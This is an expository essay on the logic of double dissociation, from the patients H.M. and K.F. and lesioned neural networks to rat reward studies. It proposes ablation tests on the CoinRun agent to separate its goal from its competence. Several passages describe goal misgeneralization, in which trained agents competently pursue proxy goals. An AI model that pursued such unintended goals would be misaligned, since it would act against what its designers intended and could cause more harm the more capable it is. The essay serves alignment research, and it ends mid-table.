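# Double dissociation as a test of whether goals and competence are separate in neural networks

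## What is a double dissociation, and why apply it to goals and competence?

A double dissociation is a pattern of test results from which neuropsychologists infer that two mental functions depend on separate parts of the brain. It requires two lesions (areas of brain damage), usually in different patients. One lesion impairs function A and spares function B, and the other does the reverse. Either result alone is only a single dissociation.

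Researchers can also switch off chosen parts of an artificial neural network and record what it can no longer do, so they can make the same inference. They could test whether a trained network's goal (what it pursues) depends on different parts of the network than its competence (how well it can pursue that goal).

A person shows a dissociation when they do extremely badly on one task and normally, or very much better, on another. Damasceno (2010) points out in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* that the term does not refer to a severed connection between two brain regions.

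### H.M. and K.F.

The textbook pair of patients comes from memory research. Henry Molaison, known in the literature as H.M., had severe epilepsy that drugs did not control. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including tissue in the region of the hippocampus. The seizures became much rarer, but H.M. lost almost all ability to form lasting memories of new events.

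In *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) described his condition fourteen years after his operation. He did not recognize neighbours who had got to know him since then. During a stay in a research hospital, he rang for the night nurse on three nights, apologized, and asked where he was and how he had got there. His intelligence had not declined. His IQ was 104 shortly before the operation and 118 in 1962, but his memory quotient in 1962, measured on a scale from the same family of tests, was 64.

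H.M. kept his short-term memory. His digit span, the longest string of numbers a person can repeat immediately, was essentially normal, according to an article in The Nation on Brenda Milner's early work with him. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that he could hold information for about 30 seconds but could not turn it into a long-term memory. Milner and colleagues found the same limit in a maze task, where he showed some learning, very slowly, when the sequence of turns was short enough to fit into his immediate memory span.

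K.F. had the opposite problem. A motorcycle accident had fractured the left side of his skull towards the back. Eleven years later, *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) reported that he could reliably repeat only one spoken item and that his digit span was two at best. Yet he learned a list of ten spoken words in seven trials. Twenty healthy people took nine trials on average, and four of them had still not learned the list after twenty. Two months later, K.F. recalled seven of the ten words without relearning them.

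Much of the 1969 paper deals with simpler explanations for K.F.'s failures. To test whether he misheard the digits, Warrington and Shallice read him lists at one item per second and asked him to tap whenever a particular number or letter came up, which requires hearing but no storage. He caught 39 of 40 targets. To test whether he had trouble saying the words, they let him point to digits on a card instead, and he did no better. His failures varied with the number of items he had to hold. Warrington and Shallice compared this result with the known cases of amnesia and claimed a double dissociation within memory. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, still describes the two kinds of patient in those terms.

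Neither half of this double dissociation is perfect. K.F. spoke haltingly and had a verbal IQ of 79. He also did noticeably better with digits he saw than with digits he heard, so his deficit concerned one kind of short-term memory. *A cognitive nose?* notes more recent work in which patients with damage like H.M.'s also show some short-term memory impairment, though it is milder than their long-term impairment.

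### Why one patient is not enough

H.M.'s case alone would not show that long-term learning and short-term memory rely on separate machinery. Scoville's surgery impaired H.M.'s long-term learning and spared his short-term memory, but learning something for good may simply be harder than repeating it a moment later. If both tasks draw on one common resource and learning needs more of it, almost any damage will impair learning first. Damasceno makes the general point that a gap between two scores does not show that the tasks use different mental operations, because one task may just demand more cognitive resources.

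In a toy model, R is the amount of the common resource that a brain has left, from 0 to 1. Long-term learning works when R is at least 0.7, and digit span works when R is at least 0.3. A lesion that leaves R at 0.5 produces H.M.'s pattern, in which learning fails but digit span survives. No value of R produces K.F.'s pattern, because R would have to be below 0.3 for his digit span to fail and at least 0.7 for his learning to succeed. One patient like K.F. therefore rules out this explanation, however many patients like H.M. fit it.

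This is why neuropsychologists look for the reverse case. Hans-Lukas Teuber, a psychologist who had studied brain injuries in Second World War veterans, introduced the term "double dissociation" in a 1955 review of physiological psychology. He was also the third author of the 1968 report on H.M., which contains a double dissociation. H.M. did well on a card-sorting test that requires the subject to drop one rule and adopt another, but he was badly impaired at picking out photographs of faces he had seen 90 seconds earlier. A patient who had lost the front part of both frontal lobes made only one mistake with the faces but kept sorting the cards by rules that no longer applied.

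Reverse cases can be hard to find, and the contrast is often one of degree. Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025), in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, tested nine people who had poor memory spans but named, recognized and understood single words about as well as healthy people. The contrasting patient, H.S., could name only 10 of 20 pictures but repeated 39 of 60 lists of digits. The other nine averaged 24 lists and healthy people averaged 55, so her span was also impaired, but less than theirs. Theorists still dispute how much can be concluded from such patterns, and Bormann (2026) replies to three of them in *Both dissociations need to be considered*.

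### Networks and how to damage them

An artificial neural network consists of simple elements called units, which stand in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. In a network that plays a video game, the first layer receives the pixels on the screen and the last layer scores each possible move. Activations change with every new picture, while the weights stay the same until somebody trains the network further.

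Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, sets those weights by trial and error. The network, called an agent, acts in an environment, and a reward function written by the designers scores what happens. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Nobody assigns goals to some units and skills to others. If the trained network has such a division, it arose during training, and experimenters have to find it.

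The nearest equivalent of a lesion in a neural network is ablation. The experimenter picks some units and, while the network runs, replaces their activations with zero, with their average value, or with the values they took on some other input. If the network then fails at a task, its performance depended in some way on what those units carried. Unlike a researcher studying patients with brain damage, the experimenter can choose the site and undo the damage. The experimenter can also make a different ablation in the same network and repeat the test, whereas comparing H.M. with K.F. meant comparing two people who differed in far more than the location of their injuries.

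### Failing by goal and failing by capability

The idea that goals and competence might be separable comes from how trained agents fail. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach.

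The agent generally ignored the coin and continued competently to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same moves, and the agent had learned to go right. To check that it was not heading for the wall instead, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Placing the coin randomly in as few as 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for the coin.

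Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In a new setting, the agent keeps its capabilities but pursues an unintended goal. That goal, here reaching the right-hand end of the level, is a proxy goal. They contrast this with a failure of capability generalization, or capability failure for short, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. An example is a CoinRun agent that dies or gets stuck on the way.

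Their formal version asks which of two kinds of explanation better fits the agent's trajectory τ, the record of what it did. One kind treats the agent as pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a mere device d, a fixed rule for moving that aims at nothing:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior weight of each candidate explanation. Goal misgeneralization means that reward in the new setting is low but p_agt is, on average, larger than p_dev. Langosco and colleagues calculated both sums in a small grid world. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to its target's former location and about 0.07 for one that had memorized a single route and moved at random elsewhere. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

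*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines goal misgeneralization in a way that does not depend on reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there with little training compared with learning from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if, without any tuning, that behaviour can be viewed as doing the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. If it lacks those capabilities, the failure is one of capability.

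One of their agents failed in both ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with an expert partner it could follow. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner smoothly around every obstacle and its score fell.

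This somewhat resembles a double dissociation, with changes of setting in place of lesions, but it falls short for two reasons. An agent stuck in a corner doesn't show what it would pursue if it could move, so we can't tell whether the upside-down view left its goal intact. Also, neither change altered the network itself.

### From behaviour to parts

Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the model to contain a representation of a goal, or any "desire" to pursue it. They count a capability as a goal consistent with the model's behaviour if the model shows it without tuning. This is a reasonable way to classify failures, but it leaves open what is inside the network.

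The CoinRun agent might have one part that sets where to go and another that works out how to get there past the next enemy. It might equally have a large set of habits, such as "when the screen looks like this, jump right", in which direction and skill are the same thing. Either network would run past the coin and look competent. So although goal and competence are clearly distinct in behaviour, we can't tell from this behaviour whether they correspond to separable parts of the network.

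Two measures and two lesions could help test whether an agent's goals and competence are separate. Choice, the measure of the goal, is whether the agent heads for the coin or the end of the level when they are in different directions. Success, the measure of competence, is how often the agent reaches an outcome it is pursuing. The following pattern would suggest separate parts.

| | Which outcome the agent makes for | How well it gets there |
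|---|---|---|
| Lesion to the supposed goal component | Changed | Spared |
| Lesion to the supposed competence component | Spared | Impaired |

After the goal lesion, the CoinRun agent would no longer head right by default. It might go to the coin or somewhere else, but it would still get past the obstacles on its way. After the competence lesion, it would still head right, past the coin, but would run into the first enemy.

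Both rows matter, for the same reason that psychologists needed K.F. as well as H.M. Getting past an enemy takes accurate timing, whereas continuing to move right takes almost no skill. Crude damage anywhere in the network might therefore ruin the agent's timing without changing its direction, even if the network had no separate goal component. A lesion that redirects the agent without making it clumsy would be harder to obtain in this game, and would be much stronger evidence that goals and competence are separate.

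The answer matters in practice because the two kinds of failure do not respond to the same remedies. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model scores the states that a plan would lead to. A better transition model will probably fix some capability failures, because the agent predicts the effects of its actions more accurately. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. Likewise, more practice with enemies would make the CoinRun agent run past the coin more often.

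An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can also do more harm than an incompetent one. In the sphere game, the agent that faithfully followed the misleading partner scored well below zero, while one that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Ngo and colleagues' example assumes the separation that a double dissociation is supposed to test. Some real systems do have this separation. PlaNet, an agent they describe, chooses its actions with a transition model and a reward model that its makers built as distinct components. The CoinRun agent was not built this way, and Ngo and colleagues regard it as an open question how far networks of its kind plan towards internally represented goals. An engineer could hope to correct the agent's goal and leave its skill intact if the goal has its own component, but if goal and skill are a single set of habits, any change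 to what the agent pursues must also change how it plays.

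## When does a double dissociation prove separate parts?

A double dissociation proves that two tasks depend on separate parts only if several assumptions about the system and the damage are true. The full argument has five premises:

- Lesion 1 impairs task A and spares task B.
- Lesion 2 impairs task B and spares task A.
- Damage only subtracts. It can weaken or remove components, but it can't add new ones.
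- Both patients had the same components, doing the same jobs, before their injuries.
- Lesions respect the boundaries of components, so each component either stops working or carries on as before.

A double dissociation implies that A and B each need some component that the other can do without. Lesion 1 disabled some set of components. A failed, so it needed at least one of them. B survived, so it needed none of them. The same reasoning about lesion 2 shows that B needs a component that A can do without.

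*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) discusses the names neuropsychologists give these assumptions. Max Coltheart calls the idea that damage only subtracts "subtractivity", and Alfonso Caramazza calls the idea that healthy people share the same components "universality". Whether the assumption about boundaries holds is partly luck. Coltheart concedes that if all the components occupied the same tissue, almost any injury would affect all of them, and studying patients would tell us nothing about how the mind divides up its work.

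Subtractivity and universality are easier to satisfy in an artificial network, because an experimenter can freeze the weights so that the network can't reorganize itself, and can make each lesion in its own copy of the network. The assumption about boundaries is harder to satisfy, because the lesions are supposed to reveal those boundaries.

### When damage is partial

Real lesions often impair a component without destroying it. Tim Shallice, who had tested K.F. with Warrington, examined such partial damage in a 1988 book and found that a loosely defined double dissociation does not even rule out that both tasks depend on a single resource.

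Suppose patient P scores 90 on task A and 60 on task B, while patient Q scores 20 on A and 40 on B. Each patient does better on a different task, but Q does worse than P on both, so Q may have more of the same damage. This could happen if performance on A holds up under light damage and then collapses, while performance on B declines steadily. Shallice's stricter pattern requires P to score higher than Q on A, and Q to score higher than P on B. If Q scored 40 on A and 80 on B, a single resource could not explain the scores, because whichever patient had more of it should do at least as well as the other on both tasks.

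The stricter pattern still doesn't help if the tasks share two components. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, imagines a system that names rectangles and ovals and sends both shapes through the same two modules. Module 1 handles rectangles more easily, and module 2 handles ovals more easily. With some invented numbers, the minimum each module must retain might be:

| | Module 1 | Module 2 |
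|---|---|---|
| To name a rectangle | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| To name an oval | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Damage that reduces module 1 to 0.5 abolishes ovals and spares rectangles, while reducing module 2 to 0.5 does the opposite. The result is a perfect double dissociation by Shallice's stricter standard, even though both shapes need both modules.

Glymour asked which structures any method could recover from patients' abilities and disabilities. He began with the generous assumptions that damage always removes a component or connection outright and that every possible combination of damage eventually turns up in some patient. Under these conditions, researchers can often settle on the right structure, though they can't be sure that they have. Suppose a system has two inputs and two outputs, and each input can lead to each output. If all four routes pass through one hub, a patient who can still get from input 1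 to output 1 and from input 2 to output 2 must have all four abilities. A patient with only those two abilities would rule out the hub.

This reasoning fails when Glymour allows for partial damage. A partly damaged hub might lose its most demanding route and keep the other three, the same pattern that separate connections would produce. He concludes that researchers can't identify even simple structures this way unless they already know which tasks demand the most from each module.

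The shape-naming example suggests a remedy, which is to increase the damage until a module stops working completely. If either module did, naming would fail for both shapes and the double dissociation would disappear. Doctors can't arrange this in patients, but an experimenter can damage a network step by step. The experimenter must still find the whole module, because ablating half of its units is still partial damage.

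### Could a single quantity produce both results?

Shallice's argument assumes that having more of a resource never makes performance worse. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner objected that a single quantity might help one task and harm another. To test for this with state-trace analysis, a researcher plots scores on one task against scores on the other, with one point per condition, and checks whether one underlying quantity could have produced all the points.

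Here is an invented example:

| Condition | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| No lesion | 95 | 95 |
| Lesion 1 | 40 | 95 |
| Lesion 2 | 95 | 60 |
| Lesion 3 | 60 | 50 |

Without the last row, this is a textbook double dissociation, but a single quantity could still explain it if the healthy system had a medium amount, lesion 1 lowered it, and lesion 2 raised it. Performance on task A would improve as the quantity rose from low to medium and then level off. Performance on task B would stay level until the quantity passed medium and then get worse. With A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical, the points would move from (40, 95) to (95, 95) and then down to (95, 60) as the quantity rose.

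If only one quantity changes, and it moves each task's score in only one direction, the points must lie on a curve that never rises or on one that never falls. The difference between lesions 1 and 2 requires a falling curve, but lesion 3 lowers both scores compared with no lesion, which requires a rising one. Dunn and Kirsner call this combination a reversed association, and it shows that at least two quantities changed.

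Sibley and Kello (2005) built a network in which one quantity really does produce a double dissociation, as Davies describes. They multiplied the total input to each hidden unit by a number called the gain:

input to unit j = γ × (a₁w₁ⱼ + a₂w₂ⱼ + … + aₙwₙⱼ)

The network was trained with the gain γ set to 1, and the gain was changed afterwards. The network handled new items better than exceptions to the general pattern at low gain, and exceptions better than new items at high gain, though no component had been removed. An ablation in a game-playing agent might similarly turn the activity of later layers up or down, affecting its choices in one case and its skill in the other.

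State-trace analysis counts quantities, and a quantity need not be a separate part. For example, a network's overall gain and its overall amount of damage are two quantities, but neither is located in a particular place. Theories with separate modules can also imply that two factors have additive effects on a composite measure. Henson (2011) warns in *How to discover modules in mind and brain* that researchers cannot reason backwards from additive effects to whether there is more than one module.

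### Back-up strategies

The basic argument also assumes that a patient who still succeeds at a task does it in the usual way. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, shows why this matters using two tasks, writing on a blackboard and picking fruit. A right-handed person normally stands up and uses the right hand for both.

A right-handed woman normally uses her right hand and her legs both to write and to pick fruit. If she injures her right hand, she can no longer write properly, but she can pick fruit with her left. If she injures her legs, she can write from a chair, but she can't pick fruit from one. The two tasks use the same body parts and differ only in which of them she can do without. Somebody who saw only the writing and the fruit would observe a double dissociation, and might wrongly conclude that she has one system for writing and another for picking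 fruit.

Lesions show which parts a task can't be done without. If another part can substitute for the one a task normally uses, a lesion will make the part it normally uses look irrelevant. For example, a person who can still pick fruit without her right hand may normally use that hand to pick it.

Subtractivity doesn't exclude this, because the injured person has not grown a new limb. Davies points out that patients can likewise compensate by using their intact components in a new way. A network may also have units that can take over from ablated ones. Suppose the same units in the CoinRun agent normally control both its direction and the timing of its jumps, and other units can take over direction but not timing. Ablating the shared units would ruin the agent's jumps and leave its direction intact, so those units would look like a component for competence alone.

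### When damage improves performance

Components that inhibit each other cause a different problem. Glymour left inhibitory connections out of his diagrams, and noted that if they were included, an injury could produce abilities that healthy people lack. Neuroscientists call it a paradoxical lesion effect when damage improves performance or a second lesion reverses the harm done by an earlier one.

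The best-known example is the Sprague effect, which James Sprague reported in 1966. Cats that had lost the visual cortex on one side ignored objects on the opposite side. When Sprague then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head, on the side where the cortex was intact, the cats started responding to those objects again.

A toy model with two centres that inhibit each other reproduces this. Each centre turns the head towards one side, and does so if its activation is at least 5:

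x = 10 − y/2

y = 10 − x/2

Both activations are about 6.7, so the animal responds to both sides. If a lesion reduces the outside input to x from 10 to 6, x falls to 1.3, y rises to 9.3, and the animal ignores one side. If a second lesion then removes y, x rises to 6 and the animal responds to that side again.

In this model, y had its own function and happened to suppress x, but it was not a component for ignoring things. Naming a part after whatever changes when it is removed is therefore risky. If an ablation made the CoinRun agent turn towards the coin, the ablated units might have set its goal, or they might have had some other function and suppressed an existing tendency to approach coins as a side effect.

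### Double dissociations in small networks

Psychologists have found double dissociations in many artificial networks that have no separate modules for the two tasks. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a network that reads words by way of their meanings. Connections from the letters to a hidden layer lead to a rough version of the meaning, and a loop between the meaning units and some "clean-up" units refines it. The network uses all of these connections for both concrete and abstract words.

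Removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden layer severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words and impaired its reading of concrete words less. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more. Concrete words have more features of meaning, so the network had learned stronger attractors for them. An attractor is a stable pattern of activity that similar patterns settle into. The stronger attractors let the network recover a concrete word from a poor first approximation, but they also made it rely more on the loop through the clean-up units.

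Plaut's lesions revealed a real division in the network between a pathway that made a first approximation and one that refined it. An observer who called these "the abstract-word module" and "the concrete-word module" would correctly identify two parts but misunderstand what they did.

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a simpler task. Their network had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs, and learned to copy strings of eight ones and zeros. If the first four digits were all the same, it had to flip the last three. This gave 224 strings that followed the rule and 32 exceptions. Some kinds of damage affected the two very differently:

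| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cutting one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cutting another input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Rescaling all weights equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Statistical tests can exaggerate such differences. Bullinaria and Chater also examined 10,000 cases in which the weights were completely random, so the network should have got about half the digits wrong on both kinds of string. A difference that their test should have produced about once appeared 85 times. On another task, which depended on whether the number of ones was odd or even, they found fewer differences than chance would predict. How often dissociations appear therefore depends heavily on the task, even before the network has learned anything.

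Researchers have to look inside a network as well as damage it to find out whether dissociations reflect what its units have learned. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained 20 networks on the same copying task and silenced each of the 16 hidden units in turn. In an average network, silencing hurt performance more on the exceptions for about five of the units, and more on the rule strings for about four. In the one network they analysed in detail, ten units encoded single digits, and silencing them hurt performance on the rule strings. Three others encoded the exceptional patterns, and silencing those hurt performance on the exceptions. The remaining three had no role the researchers could interpret, and the network did almost as well without them.

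In this network, the lesions matched a division of labour that had arisen in training. A second network classified logical arguments, and its lesion results were more misleading. Silencing one unit caused 192 errors, all on "if … then" arguments, and silencing another caused the same number, all on "not both … and" arguments. But the first unit had also learned to respond to "not both … and", which the errors did not reveal. Similarly, an ablation that left an agent's goal unchanged would not show that the ablated units carried no information about the goal.

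Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that chance alone can produce double dissociations. Damaging a network at random many times gives a bell curve of results, with a few lesions at one end that mostly hurt task A and a few at the other end that mostly hurt task B.

Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) later did this on a large scale, in work that Davies discusses. They made 13,720 random lesions to a single network that formed the plurals of nouns and the past tenses of verbs. Each lesion removed 1% of the connections. By their strictest definition of a dissociation, the network had to keep at least 95% of its original accuracy on one kind of word and no more than 50% on the other. By this definition, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and one lesion did the reverse. A long enough search can therefore turn up a double dissociation in a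 network with a single route, which is a problem for neuropsychology because it pays most attention to its rarest patients.

The kind of damage can matter too. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, survey five ways to damage a network: cutting connections, adding noise to weights, removing units, adding noise to activations and shrinking all the weights. Modellers had often treated these as interchangeable, but Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2007) had used the differences between methods to explain a difference between two groups of patients. In their network, cutting connections impaired the naming of all kinds of object, as semantic dementia usually does. Adding noise to the weights made the network especially bad at naming animals, as patients with herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, often are.

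Guest and colleagues tried to reproduce this with two sets of 48 objects and succeeded with one. With the other, cutting connections made the network worse at naming artefacts than animals, the opposite of the special difficulty with animals. They traced the disagreement to statistical details of the training examples, including how many features each object had. Birds averaged about 42 features and tools about 25 in the set that reproduced the original result, compared with 36 and 24 in the other. In a different model, which carries out routine sequences of actions, every kind of damage except shrinking the weights had much the same effect.

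If an experimenter uses one kind of ablation to change an agent's goal and another to impair its skill, the result might reflect a difference between the ablations. Even if both ablations are the same kind, the double dissociation could come from how often the agent encountered certain situations in training.

### Do they survive in larger networks?

Bullinaria and Chater (2010), in *Double dissociation, modularity, and distributed organization*, reject the claim that distributed networks, including their own, undermine the inference from double dissociation to modularity. They argue that the double dissociations seen in small distributed networks typically do not carry over to larger ones. Shallice had complained that in very small networks a single unit or connection can matter too much, which is unlikely in a realistic system. Bullinaria and Chater's network had twice as many hidden units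 as the task required, yet removing one could still make half the answers of one kind wrong.

This answer works well against demonstrations that depend on one or two crucial units, but less well against Plaut, whose lesions removed large fractions of two pathways. Those pathways had different functions, though, so his network isn't an example of a double dissociation in a uniform system either. The simulations therefore give strong reasons to doubt the labels that researchers attach to parts, but weaker reasons to doubt that the parts differ at all.

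Real modules are also harder to find with random lesions in larger networks. Bullinaria and Chater imagine an arithmetic network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 others. A random lesion of 5 units would miss the division units about 24% of the time, but one of 20 units would miss them only about 0.3% of the time, so nearly every lesion of that size would damage division. Failing to find a double dissociation with random lesions is therefore poor evidence that a large network has no modules. The experimenter needs another way to choose which units to ablate.

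### Evidence rather than proof

Teuber wrote in 1955 that a double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof" of separate functions. The simulations show that it is not conclusive, because the same pattern can appear without separate modules for the two tasks. Davies replies that this matters only if neuropsychologists think a double dissociation logically implies separate modules, and he doubts that many ever did. He sees a double dissociation as ordinary evidence, which supports one theory over another if the finding is more probable under the first.

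Let T₂ be the theory that two tasks have separate systems, T₁ the theory that they share one, and DD the finding of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The last term is the relative probability of the theories before the finding. The likelihood ratio, in square brackets, is how much the finding changes that relative probability.

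Davies works through an example with a cartoon brain that has only two locations. If there is one system, spread over the whole brain, he sets the chance that two patients show a double dissociation at 0.001. If there are two systems, both might be spread over the whole brain, and the chance is still 0.001. If each system has its own location instead, the chance is 0.1 when the patients' lesions are in different places and 0 when they are in the same place, which averages 0.05. Giving these two arrangements equal weight makes the chance 0.0255 if there are two systems, so the likelihood ratio is 25.5 in favor of two systems.

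If a scan shows that the lesions are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5. This increase depends on both patients having their systems in the same places. If the locations were as likely to be swapped between patients as not, knowing the lesion sites would leave the ratio at 25.5. Copies of one trained network avoid this problem because their systems are in the same places.

A ratio of 25.5 is substantial, but it can't make a very improbable theory probable. If other evidence had already made a single system 100 times more probable than separate parts, the single system would still be about four times more probable after the double dissociation.

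K.F.'s case was persuasive because the main rival theory almost ruled it out. In the 1960s, the dominant model held that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. When Warrington first suggested that K.F. had lost short-term memory but kept long-term memory, Shallice told her that this was "theoretically impossible". A similar double dissociation would have been much less persuasive if the rival theory had described a network that produces such patterns whenever its gain changes.

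The relative frequency of the two halves of a double dissociation is also informative. In Plunkett and Bandelow's single-route network, one half was 126 times as common as the other. They point out that a theory with separate routes gives no particular reason to expect such a large imbalance. Lesions are easy to repeat in a network, so an experimenter can count how often each pattern occurs instead of reporting only the most striking pair.

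### Which conclusions hold up

Glymour thinks that when damage is partial, a double dissociation still supports the modest conclusion that some module takes part in task A and a different module takes part in task B. Each task may still need the other's module. Even this conclusion needs other evidence that the dissociation doesn't come from a change in some property of the whole system, such as gain.

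A double dissociation also doesn't show how much of the system is separate. Chater compares a person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts with another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The digestion of the two foods shares almost everything apart from some subtle chemistry. Even a dramatic dissociation could therefore come from a tiny separate component.

Research on reading aloud shows both the value and the limits of this evidence. Patients with surface dyslexia can pronounce invented words such as "slint" but make "pint" rhyme with "mint", while patients with phonological dyslexia can read "pint" but struggle with "slint". Seidenberg and McClelland (1989) built a network that pronounced more than 97% of its 2,897 training words, both regular and irregular, through a single route. But to explain the patients, they and their colleagues turned to a larger model with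 a second route through word meanings. The main rival model also has two routes.

The two camps still disagree about what the routes do. In the rival model, only one route can read irregular words correctly, while in the model that grew out of Seidenberg and McClelland's work, both can, and how much each contributes may vary from person to person. The double dissociation helped persuade both camps that there was more than one route, but they needed other evidence to argue about what each route did.

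The same limits would apply to the CoinRun agent. If one ablation changed its destination but spared its skill, and another did the reverse, it would be very hard to argue that every unit contributes equally to both. But we could not yet conclude that the units behind its choice of destination play no role in getting past enemies. To show that, we would have to remove them completely and check that no other units had taken over. To call them a goal component, we would also need to know what they compute, because they might only be suppressing a different tendency or changing the gain of later layers.

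## Do wanting, liking and learning come apart in brains?

By the 1980s, neuroscientists knew that dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others, plays a central part in reward. The dominant theory was that food, sex and drugs feel good because they release dopamine, which produces pleasure, and that animals pursue them because they feel good. If this were true, an animal without dopamine should stop enjoying rewards and therefore stop pursuing them.

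Experiments on rats led Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, to change their original view and distinguish wanting a reward from liking it, as they describe in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024). Wanting is the pull that makes an animal pursue a reward, and liking is the pleasure the animal gets from it. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) counts learning, which lets an animal predict rewards, as a third component.

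### Measuring liking in rats

How much a rat eats is a poor measure of how much it likes the food. A rat has to go to the food and voluntarily swallow it, so a rat that eats little may dislike the taste or may lack motivation. If dopamine affected only motivation, a test based on eating would make it look as though dopamine affected pleasure. Counting licks at a drinking spout has the same problem.

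Berridge used the taste-reactivity test instead. The experimenter puts a liquid into the animal's mouth and counts its facial reactions. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and rub their chins when they taste bitter quinine. Human babies, monkeys and apes make similar faces.

These reactions depend on the rat's bodily state and what it has learned, as well as on the taste. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, point out that hungry rats show more liking for sugar than full ones. Very salty water normally disgusts rats, but they react to it with liking when hormones give them an appetite for salt. Rats start to gape at a sweet taste after an experimenter pairs it with nausea. Rats whose forebrain has been disconnected still make these faces, but hunger no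 longer changes their reactions and they can't learn an aversion.

The amount a rat passively swallows can be a misleading measure of liking. Rats that are short of salt normally seek out very salty water and swallow more of it when it enters their mouths. After damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, they do neither, but their facial reactions to the taste still change from disgust to liking when they are short of salt.

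### Rats without dopamine

Berridge and his colleagues gave rats drugs that block dopamine receptors, expecting fewer liking reactions to sweetness, but the reactions did not change. The researchers then injected 6-hydroxydopamine (6-OHDA), a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Some rats lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum, two regions deep in the forebrain. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they reacted normally to a sweet solution in their mouths.

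Two further results showed that these reactions were more than a leftover reflex. The rats gaped at a sweet taste after learning to dislike it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine also increased their liking reactions to another sweet taste. Berridge and his colleagues concluded in 1989 that the rats still liked rewards but no longer wanted them.

The opposite manipulation, raising dopamine, supports this conclusion. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels between their neurons left the start of a runway sooner than normal mice when there was a sweet reward at the other end. They also paused less and turned back less often, but they showed no more liking than normal mice when they tasted sugar.

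Electrical stimulation can produce an even larger gap between wanting and liking. When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, long called the brain's feeding centre, rats ate more than four times as much. But they showed no more liking for sugar and, if anything, more disgust.

### Changing liking

To complete the double dissociation, researchers would need a lesion that removes liking but spares wanting. The best candidate site is the rear half of the ventral pallidum, a small structure near the lateral hypothalamus. Castro and colleagues describe it as the only site known in 2015 where damage makes rats react to sweetness with disgust. But rats with this damage also stop eating, so the lesion does not spare wanting.

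Drugs injected into the same place can also increase liking. Kyle Smith and Berridge injected DAMGO, which activates opioid receptors, into different parts of the ventral pallidum in rats. In an area of about 0.8 cubic millimetres towards the rear, DAMGO increased the rats' facial liking reactions to sugar, but it also made them eat more. In the front half, it reduced both. Another drug, bicuculline, made the rats eat more wherever in the ventral pallidum it was injected, but didn't change their liking reactions.

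The evidence is therefore stronger for one half of the double dissociation than for the other. Several manipulations change wanting without changing liking, but those that change liking in these experiments usually change eating too. This is to be expected if animals tend to want what they like, but it makes the evidence less clear-cut than that from H.M. and K.F.

The rats without dopamine help to fill the gap, because their liking could change in both directions while they still pursued nothing:

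| Condition | Pursuit or eating | Liking for a sweet taste |
|---|---|---|
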